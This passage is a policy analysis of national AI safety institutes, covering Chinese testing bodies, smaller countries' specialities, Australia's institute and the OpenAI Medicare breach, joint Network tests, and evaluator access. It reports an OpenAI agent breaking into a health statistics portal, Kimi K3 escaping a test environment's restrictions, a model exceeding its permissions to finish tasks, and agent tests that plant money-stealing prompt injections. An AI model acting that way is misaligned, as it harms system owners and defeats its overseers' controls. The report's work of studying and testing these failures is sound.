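Chinese leaders may also have had less reason to worry about their own country's models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ computing operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold that American and now Chinese rule-makers have used to identify the most powerful models. A government whose country's models are behind can first learn about the dangers from accidents elsewhere. That reason to wait is becoming weaker, since Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August 2026.

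### Could the testing be secret?

China may have more capacity to examine frontier AI than its publications show. One vice-chair of TC260's working group comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western analysts have long linked to the Ministry of State Security. Another comes from a research institute of the police ministry. These bodies have good reason to study what models can do in a cyber attack, but no reason to publish the results. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber threatened China's critical infrastructure, so his ministry has at least been following these models.

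Companies may also test in private, but a ministry that relied on what they publish would have very little information about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese developers from 2021 to September 2026 and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%. Nine had one by the launch date, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count includes years when few models anywhere were dangerous.

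There is some evidence against a large secret programme. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, wrote that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models, and urged the government to create a permanent assessment centre. Law professors might not know about classified work, but the government's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 are stronger evidence. They would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model reaches a size threshold or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or safety. According to ChinaTalk, officials would rely on "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and industry platforms for the rankings. A government confident in its own testers would probably have given them a part in deciding, although public rankings have the advantage that companies can look them up.

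Outsiders can't see whether the security ministry or the armed forces test models, whether developers hand models over before release, or how many people at CAICT do this work. In the United States, they can learn something about even a secretive programme from job advertisements, budget hearings and letters from Congress. China produces much less of this material, so the lack of a public record is weaker evidence about China than it would be about Canada.

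### Testers in one place, authority in another

Outsiders can see that the work is spread over many organisations. The industry ministry alone has two institutes with separate benchmarks. Five months after the first institute expanded its benchmark, the second justified its own project by claiming that existing frameworks were inadequate. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a third benchmark, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to evaluate frontier risks.

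Testing outside the state is growing too. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform and reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold (list of posts on Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). It also worked with the developer Z.AI to write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models. In November the company Fangcun AI published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model was much safer than its predecessors but sometimes prioritized finishing a task over staying within its permissions.

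The table shows how little the public evidence of testing overlaps with authority over developers.

| Body | Public evidence of frontier-risk tests | Authority over developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Results in seven areas | None |
| CAICT | Benchmark since February 2026, results apparently still to come | None of its own; companies sign up for tests |
| TC260 | None; writes standards | Indirect, when regulators enforce a standard |
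| CAC | None | Strong |
| Ministry of State Security | None | Presumably strong |
| Concordia AI, Fangcun AI | Published assessments | None |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington as well. But the United States at least has a weak central testing body, CAISI. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of an October 2026 essay by Lee and Hedlin, points out that China has no equivalent and that several ministries share oversight of AI companies.

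Dispersal can't be the whole explanation, because governments can gather scattered people when they want to, as Britain did in 2023. China's leaders could presumably do it faster, but they haven't done so in public. This suggests that political priority is the underlying cause and dispersal is largely its result, although rivalry between ministries may cause delays even after the leaders have decided. TC260's working group may be a step towards an institute, since it puts the head of the best-known testing laboratory in charge of officials from the security bodies.

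China is the strongest evidence against the simplest version of the leverage explanation. Many of its best models are open-weight, so after release Chinese testers have deeper access to them than AISI usually gets to American models. Testing before release matters more in China, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but the state could order developers to cooperate. China therefore probably doesn't lack access. A shortage of local talent or money is only slightly more plausible as an explanation, since China has the researchers and a team costing $13 million a year would be a trivial expense. China is a weaker test of the explanation based on security agencies, because outsiders can't see their work.

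The draft export controls may soon force the government to name a tester. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, they would ban exports of AI systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from a sandbox (a closed test environment) or copying themselves. Leaderboards don't show whether a model can do any of this, so somebody would have to build and run tests, preferably before the developer puts the weights online. But the ban would apply only to exports and would exempt technology that is already public, so a developer might try to release a model before anyone has tested it.

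## What smaller countries' institutes specialise in

A government with a dozen testers has to decide which risks to leave out, while China has enough researchers for several bodies to work on the same risks. Most of the smaller institutes concentrate on one or two things, such as testing models in Asian languages or writing guides for companies, and rely on others for the rest. Some of their work is useful well beyond their own countries, but there is no public sign that it has won any of them access to an unreleased frontier model.

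### Why a small team does one job

Much of the work in a good test comes before anyone runs it. Britain's AISI, for example, spent five months building its hardest cyber range. Suppose, using invented figures, that a credible set of tests for one kind of risk takes six person-years to build, and that testing each model then takes half a person-year. A small institute with 12 testers that builds one set can test 12 models in its first year. If it builds two sets, it can't test any models that year, because building them takes all its staff time.

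If two such institutes each try to cover both risks, neither will have any results that year. If they divide the two risks between them and exchange results, each institute will know how 12 models did on both risks.

Exchanging test results only works if the results apply in both countries. AISI's cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview apply in Kenya as well as in the UK, but testers in London can't easily find out whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili. The exchange also fails when a government keeps its results secret, as it will with many weapons tests.

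Before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, CSIS argued that institutes could save time and money by coordinating their roles and not repeating each other's research. It also warned that cooperation takes up the time of the few officials who can credibly claim expertise in AI safety. This affects small institutes most. An institute with 12 testers loses 8% of its testing staff if one of them spends the year on international meetings.

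### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's institute, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, works closely with IMDA, the government's technology and media regulator. IMDA introduced AI Verify, a testing framework for companies, in 2022, two years before the centre became the national safety institute. In 2024 IMDA added Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for language models. Users can connect a model, test it with standard sets of questions, and then attack it with prompts designed to get round its safeguards.

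Singapore's other speciality is testing across languages and cultures. In late 2024 IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries to provoke four models into giving stereotyped answers, in English and in their own languages. More of the successful attempts were in the Asian languages than in English, and a developer that tested only in English would have missed those. But the participants chose their own prompts, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would get such an answer. The exercise also measured bias, which is a real harm but a different one from help with a weapon or a cyber attack. Singapore has published nothing comparable to AISI's cyber ranges.

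Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which also certifies the security of IT products and runs the national exams for software engineers. Its best-known publications are guides for companies. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) lists ten things to check in a system built on a language model, including harmful output, privacy, fairness and robustness, and gives examples of how to check them. A companion guide explains how to run a red-teaming exercise, from planning the attacks to fixing the weaknesses they reveal.

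The guides are useful to a bank that is about to put a chatbot on its website. They contain no results for any model, so a minister can't use them to judge whether the newest model is dangerous. Araujo and colleagues describe Japan's standards work as light-touch development of common procedures, and contrast it with the EU's, which feeds into regulation. Japanese companies are therefore not legally required to follow the guides.

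### South Korea

South Korea has a law that mentions its institute, which Singapore and Japan mostly lack. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute under the science ministry. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory.

It has also tested models from South Korean companies. In December 2025 the science ministry announced results for Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the internet company Kakao. The testers used one set of prompts on general harms, such as violent or discriminatory language. The institute built a second set on dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons. According to the ministry, Kakao's model was safer than similarly sized models from Meta and Mistral.

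Few small institutes have published a comparison like this that names the models, but the foreign models in it were far from the frontier, and a government ministry has an interest in a good result for a company from its own country. The test doesn't show that the institute could get an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. South Korea might find it easier to get one from its own developers, which have to work with the ministry anyway.

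### Canada, France and India

Canada's institute mainly funds outside research. It is part of the federal industry department, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that already managed much of the national AI strategy, runs an independent research programme for it. One CIFAR-funded group is working on tools to help courts recognise AI-generated evidence. Another studies bias against people who write in non-standard dialects.

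The funding lets Canada use its strong universities without hiring professors into government. A researcher with a two-year grant can develop a better testing method, but a minister who wants to know within days what a new model can do needs government staff to examine it. Canada's National Research Council, the government's own laboratory, can do some work at the government's direction, but there is no public evidence that it tests frontier models before release.

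France's speciality is measurement. Its institute, INESIA, includes the national metrology laboratory, LNE, which tests all kinds of products and had been evaluating AI systems for years before INESIA existed. In 2021 LNE published a certification standard for AI processes. LNE's auditors examine how companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain their AI systems, and certify those that meet the requirements. Certification provides some evidence about a company's practices but very little about what a particular model can do.

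LNE moved closer to frontier AI in May 2024, when, according to CSIS, it joined Inria, the national computer-science institute, in a programme to develop evaluation methods for general-purpose models. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model by using different settings, and a metrology laboratory could help make their results comparable. But even a well-calibrated test is of limited use to France if its testers get the model only when it is released to the public.

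India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub-and-spoke organisation, in which the government chooses topics and universities, companies and other partners do the work. Projects it selected later that year include detecting deepfakes, finding gender bias in models that advise farmers, and building a tool to test the security of AI systems. These problems matter a great deal in India, and foreign institutes are unlikely to solve them for Indian farmers. But the hub has few testing staff of its own to send to a developer, and the projects were chosen more for their usefulness in India than for what they would reveal about the next frontier model.

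### Kenya

Kenya mainly contributes knowledge of language and local use. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Kenya among the participants in an exercise that tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, and Kenya covered Swahili.

More than 100 million people speak Swahili, and Kenya has a better claim to test models in it than any other member of the Network. This gives Kenya a useful speciality that costs very little. However, it does not appear to have a permanent team that could test a model alone, and without one it has to wait for larger partners to organise the next exercise.

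### Australia before the breach

Australia's institute is the newest of the group and had not settled on a speciality when a serious incident tested it. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced the institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million. If that has to last four years, it is about US$5 million a year, less than even a cheap team of 20 would cost. Yet the institute's first job advertisements covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyber attack, loss of control, influence operations and wider risks to society, according to hey.paris, a personal blog on technology policy.

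The blog argues that Australia needs a niche, because other institutes will want more than "a willingness to participate" in return for their cooperation. Australia imports its AI, so testing a model after its worldwide release is, in the blog's view, closer to documenting problems than preventing them. It suggests the institute could test how models handle Indigenous names, regional accents and Australian law, which nobody abroad is likely to check.

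On its website in June 2026, Australia's AI Safety Institute listed three broad goals: analysing and testing new models, helping regulators, and shaping international rules. It is part of the industry department and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence agency, and with CSIRO, the national science agency. For the multilingual exercise in early 2025, before the institute existed, the government borrowed researchers from CSIRO, a university, a non-profit and two small companies. It had few testers of its own but could evidently find them when it needed to.

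It also had some access. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised, in a voluntary agreement, to share findings on its models' capabilities and risks with the institute and to take part in joint evaluations. By 4 June the Australian government had also received Mythos Preview, according to Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), a member of parliament's summary of press coverage. The Signals Directorate welcomed the news. The government was to use the model to find weaknesses in Australian systems, and two weeks later a different company's model found one.

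### The Medicare breach

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was using an internal agent to research public spending on medicine, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament.

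The portal, an old system separate from Medicare's own, let the public request statistics. The agent got the server to run commands sent through the request form, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

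OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. It did not tell the Australian government until 29 days later, when it emailed an address meant for public tip-offs at 2.42 am on 10 September. Nobody at the responsible agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

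A better-staffed institute would probably not have prevented any of this. The agent was internal, so a test of OpenAI's public models would have missed it, and even a normal pre-deployment test may come too late when the accident happens inside the company. The institute might have helped in September by quickly judging how serious the agent's behaviour was, but it wasn't on the notification list.

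### What the breach changed

Australia was already moving towards tighter rules before it heard about the breach, so the breach does not explain everything that followed. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had promised national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. In July the government created an Office of AI to design them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), and parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. Sowetan's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) also reports that the government's language on regulation was hardening before the news came out.

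The government responded quickly after September, though. It commissioned a review across its agencies and accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Developers of frontier AI would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly.

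The institute's role could grow here. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites officials who said the institute would carry out the independent assessments. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes its job more loosely as technical expertise and oversight. The government has published no draft law, start date or definition of the companies it wants to cover.

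| | Before the government knew | By early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Test models, help regulators, shape rules | The same, plus a proposed role in compulsory evaluations |
| Power over developers | None | None yet; legislation planned for 2027 |
| Access | Mythos Preview for defence; joint evaluations promised by Anthropic | No public sign of a change |
| Money | A$29.9 million | Parliamentary committee wants more; apparently no increase announced |

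The table supports only the claim that the breach helped to produce plans, and that these would require more capacity than the institute has. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked a fair question in response to the November announcement: "Where are those people in the plan?" Governments normally fund extra capacity through their annual budgets, so the budget due in 2027 will be a better test than the first three months.

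In October the joint committee went further on access, recommending that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia has some bargaining power because OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in planned data centres that still need government clearance. But a condition on training would give the government little hold over a company that trains elsewhere, and the companies already regard Australian copyright law as a barrier to training in Australia.

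In its final report, the committee proposed placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies. That would at least address a breach like the one in June, since an insider can watch internal agents. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee added that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the network of safety institutes. The evaluators would then probably be British or American, and Australia would again depend on what they could share.

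### Chosen or inherited

Most of these specialities seem to come from work that predates the institutes. Singapore already had a testing framework, France had a metrology laboratory, and Canada had CIFAR. Building on what a good organisation already does saves a government years, but it means these institutes didn't begin by asking which risk nobody else was covering.

| Country | Host or lead body | Speciality | Where it came from | Public evidence of use abroad |
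| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | University centre, with IMDA | Testing tools, languages, agents | IMDA's earlier work | Co-led a multilingual test; free toolkit |
| Japan | IT promotion agency | Guides and procedures | Host's work on security and skills | Co-led the same test |
| South Korea | State research institute | Tests of Korean models | Host and domestic industry | Took part in the same test |
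| Canada | Industry department, with CIFAR | Funded research | CIFAR and universities | Took part in the same test |
| France | Existing agencies, under INESIA | Measurement | Metrology laboratory | Took part in the same test |
| Australia | Industry department | Not settled | – | Contributed researchers to the same test |
| India | Network of research institutions | Projects for Indian needs | Existing universities | Not established |
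| Kenya | Government | Swahili and local use | The population | Took part in the same test |

Singapore has the best evidence that others use its work. Seven other governments and the EU joined it in a testing exercise, which is a reasonable sign of demand. Joining a test is still a weaker endorsement than adopting a tool for one's own work, as other governments and developers have done with Britain's Inspect.

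Developers don't seem to cooperate with these institutes because of their specialities. Anthropic offered Australia's institute joint evaluations within months of its opening, before it could have had any reputation. Anthropic more likely wanted good relations with a government whose business it hoped to win. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* also covers start-ups, training and help for the public service. Japan has an agreement with Anthropic that resembles the British and American ones, and its guides may have helped to show that it was a competent partner. But even when Japan received Mythos in June, the public discussions went through its finance minister, not its safety institute.

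A speciality might still bring access if it solved a problem for the developer. AISI has done this by finding flaws in safeguards that companies wanted to fix before release. Safeguards are often weaker in languages that are rare in the training data, so Singapore or Kenya could plausibly offer the same service in Malay or Swahili. They would need to test the model while the company could still change it, and to show that they find flaws the company's own testers miss.

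### What a niche leaves out

Araujo and colleagues cite critics who worried that narrow specialisation would neglect competitiveness, innovation, fairness and bias. A more serious version of that complaint applies to the smaller institutes, since a country whose testers are good at languages and company guidelines may have nobody who can warn it that a new model can break into its power grid. The largest risks are also the hardest and most expensive to test for, so a small institute that picks a niche it can afford will tend to leave them to others.

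The usual reply is that Britain already tests for those risks and often publishes the results, so a second-rate copy of AISI in Ottawa or Canberra would use scarce specialists to confirm what London had already found. This is persuasive for cyber attack and most loss-of-control research, where a result applies everywhere. It is less persuasive as a plan for emergencies, because the White House's reported request in September 2026 showed that Britain's own access can stop. Every country that relied on British results would have lost them at the same time. Britain may also withhold the details that would matter most to another country's defenders.

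A small country needs two or three people who understand the large risks well enough to read a British report, see what it left out and ask the developer the right questions. They could work alongside the specialists. The risk that Britain loses access to a model is a poor reason to build eight more cyber ranges, because an American order that kept the model from Britain would presumably keep it from Australia too.

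Australia could combine the two. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests of agents should cover the methods an agent uses as well as whether it finishes the task. The agent in the Medicare case had an ordinary research task and went wrong in how it tried to complete it. An institute that became good at catching such behaviour on copies of real government websites would be working on a serious risk, and developers and other governments could use its work. The Australian government has promised its institute a larger job but has not yet said which part should come first.

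## Shared testing, open-weight models and outside evaluators

A government with a dozen testers can do more by running tests jointly with other governments, borrowing their software, testing open-weight models or hiring outside evaluators. It can learn a good deal in these ways, but it still has to negotiate with OpenAI or Anthropic for access to their unreleased models.

### The Network's joint tests

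Nine countries and the EU belong to the Network, according to the AI Security Institute. Members have run three joint exercises, mainly to compare and improve their methods.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, autumn 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | Maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Second, early 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK (leading), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Models in ordinary conversation | Following safety rules in different languages |
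| Third, 2025: fraud and data leaks | The same nine, led by Singapore | One closed, one open-weight | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Third, 2025: hacking | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two open-weight | 119 hacking exercises |

In the first exercise, three teams gave the same model the same questions and got different scores. On school maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams exchanged code and found that their programs extracted answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

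The reading test produced a wider spread, from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States, and this time the cause was not a bug. The American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. A score therefore depends partly on the tester's effort. An institute with little time for each model will tend to underestimate what the model can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it if the test is about weapons.

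The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as finding a fake passport, which an agent should refuse to do. In another, the agent reads a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, which it should ignore. The closed model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the smaller open-weight one in 23%. The best results in the second exercise were around 99%, but it used different models and tasks.

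Differences between languages were harder to interpret. The closed model passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a difference of 15 tasks, and the testers ran each task only once. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 percentage points, so it could be chance. (A task-by-task comparison would be more precise.)

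The Canadian testers read what the agents had done in Farsi and found that the agents often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they used the translated tools badly. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

AI judges could not have replaced these readers. The two AI judges the Network tried disagreed with human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the AI judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. They disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so Kenya's specialist work in Swahili would be hard to automate.

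One hacking exercise gave the agents the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped either model. But less than a year later, Britain's AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so advice based on weaker models can go out of date quickly.

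The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of the three bodies that ran the hacking tests. It therefore had people who could do this work a year before it could legally demand a model. The United States did not take part, although the testers used an American version of one of the benchmarks.

The Network took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed both changes, but says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 the members published their first guide to best practice, which should help new institutes avoid old mistakes. However, the Network's joint testing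 exercises are too slow to warn a minister about a new model. The third was under way by July 2025, and its full report came out in January 2026.

### Inspect

Britain's most widely shared tool is Inspect, the free testing software that AISI wrote. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow (including any tools it may use), and a rule for scoring the result. A tester can replace the model without changing the rest. Inspect also records what the model did at each step, so another team can find where two results diverge.

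The Network used Inspect in its first exercise and for the hacking tests in its third. Singapore ran the fraud tests on its own toolkit, Moonshot. The American centre also uses Inspect, and tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's ready-made agent, according to CAISI (2026).

Evaluators using the same software can get different scores. CAISI notes that it tends to get lower results than other evaluators on a well-known coding test, probably because it uses different instructions, agent designs and token limits. A government that downloads Inspect still has to write or borrow its hardest tests, and building a cyber range takes much longer than installing the software.

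### How far behind open-weight models are

A government can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, and the cost is often low. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, both Chinese open-weight models, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. It is harder for a government to run a very large model on its own machines. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips.

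UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated company network. It then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. CAISI used a similar comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but across five subjects.

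| Model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
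| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |

The headline figure slightly overstates how well DeepSeek's model compares with closed models. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't the best at hacking even when it was new. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones, which fits the larger gap on long attacks. But Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

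The last two rows of the table support the case for government testing. A ministry that relied on DeepSeek's publications would have put the model six months closer to the frontier than CAISI did. CAISI also has an interest, as an American agency assessing a Chinese rival, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included two sets of unpublished questions. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests to check that it was running the model properly.

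CAISI combined the scores using a method from school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and this 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

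CAISI has tested other Chinese models as well. In November 2025 it found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards.

In July 2026 the British and American centres tested Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after its release, before Moonshot, its developer, had put the weights online. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a cyber test called The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts.

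This publication came about six weeks after the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. In practice, the halt seems to have allowed tests of Chinese models.

### What they reveal about the newest closed models

Tests of open-weight models show which capabilities attackers can use without a company monitoring them or closing their accounts. For a power company's defenders, that may matter more than what a restricted American model can do. The tests also give a government's staff practice with white-box methods, and the test range they build and debug will be ready if a developer later gives them access.

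Open-weight models are a poor guide to the most advanced models. A government that tested only GLM-5.2 in July 2026 would have seen it reach step 11 of The Last Ones, about a third of the way, when the leading American models were getting almost to the end. It would also have learned nothing about whether the American models' safeguards worked.

The gap is more useful as a rough warning time. If it had stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, Kimi K3 was still short of that level, averaging 17 steps to Mythos Preview's 22. The estimate also covers only hacking. For capabilities in general, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a gap of 4 to 8 months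 in December 2025, but it took that figure from outside data.

Governments can't count on a steady supply of these models either. Alibaba has kept its two latest Qwen models closed, and China's draft export controls could hold back others.

### Hiring outside evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations already test models for developers, who use these evaluators to check their own results, try different methods and supplement their staff. A government can hire the same evaluators, but it would get their skills without their access to developers' models, because the developer decides what an evaluator may see and whom it may tell. A contract with METR is therefore most useful to a government that already has a model to test or needs somebody to build the test.

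The American centre did the second of these with Scale AI. In October 2026 they released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that either a harmless researcher or a weapon-maker might want answered. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly, and that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. They had announced the partnership 20 months earlier, so a contract doesn't necessarily save time. The government also still needs its own chemist to judge whether 67% is alarming.

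An evaluator that depends on developers for work may also hesitate to criticise them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, with no common rules and possible conflicts of interest. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings.

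A government could put the same conditions in its own contracts, as the EU partly does when it checks experts for recent work with developers. The condition about other business may be the hardest to meet, because developers are presumably the evaluators' main customers. Publishing methods and findings, as demanded in the letter, would help small states most, because they could read the results for free.

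Hurel and colleagues examine the developers' side of the problem in a study for RUSI. They rate how serious each of seven security risks is for each of six kinds of access, which range from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals and training data. They then propose safeguards and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should provide them. More broadly, they propose that everyone use the same names for levels of access, agree on standards for secure testing, and revise both as threats change.

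If developers adopted this proposal, an evaluator working for a small country could ask for a standard level of access with known safeguards instead of negotiating every detail. However, the proposal can't compel developers to agree.

### Bargaining for access

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers (countries with some economic weight but no frontier developers) should treat advanced AI as a strategic import. They lack the chips, energy and capital to build it, and an ordinary subscription gives them no security because the seller can change the terms. He wants governments to sign long-term agreements with American developers that cover public services and set guarantees for private customers.

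Leicht's main concern is using AI, but a buyer could also ask to examine it. NIST reports that CAISI will similarly help the American government's purchasing agency evaluate AI before federal offices use it. A health ministry could require tests before each upgrade of its chatbot, though it would have to be willing to go without the upgrade. The tests also wouldn't cover a model that the developer considers too dangerous to sell.

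Governments would have more to offer developers if they bought jointly. By a rough count, the Network's members other than the United States have a combined economy of $35 trillion, larger than the American economy. Chatham House suggests that a bloc could appeal to developers' interest in customers' trust and in avoiding a crisis that disrupts everyone. It sees the Network as a place to coordinate, though members did not design the Network for political action.

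Bargaining as a bloc is difficult because the members don't need each other equally. Britain coordinates the Network but usually has the best access, so it has the most to lose from a confrontation. A developer could also break up the bloc by offering one country a model a few weeks early. The United States is also a member, and the others would be bargaining with its companies.

Some countries control something that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht wants middle powers to use such bottlenecks aggressively in negotiations. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, objects that a threat to withhold supplies works only for a country that can endure American retaliation. Washington could further restrict that country's access to AI, or retaliate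 in an unrelated area such as trade or defence.

The objection is especially strong when a government only wants to test a model. A government might risk a trade dispute to keep AI running in its hospitals, but nobody would believe it would risk one to let ten testers examine a model before release. Leicht expects a complete cut-off to be rare, because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. But smaller interruptions evidently do little enough damage for the United States to use them. In June 2026 it cut off foreign users of two models for 18 days, and Anthropic was still in business afterwards.

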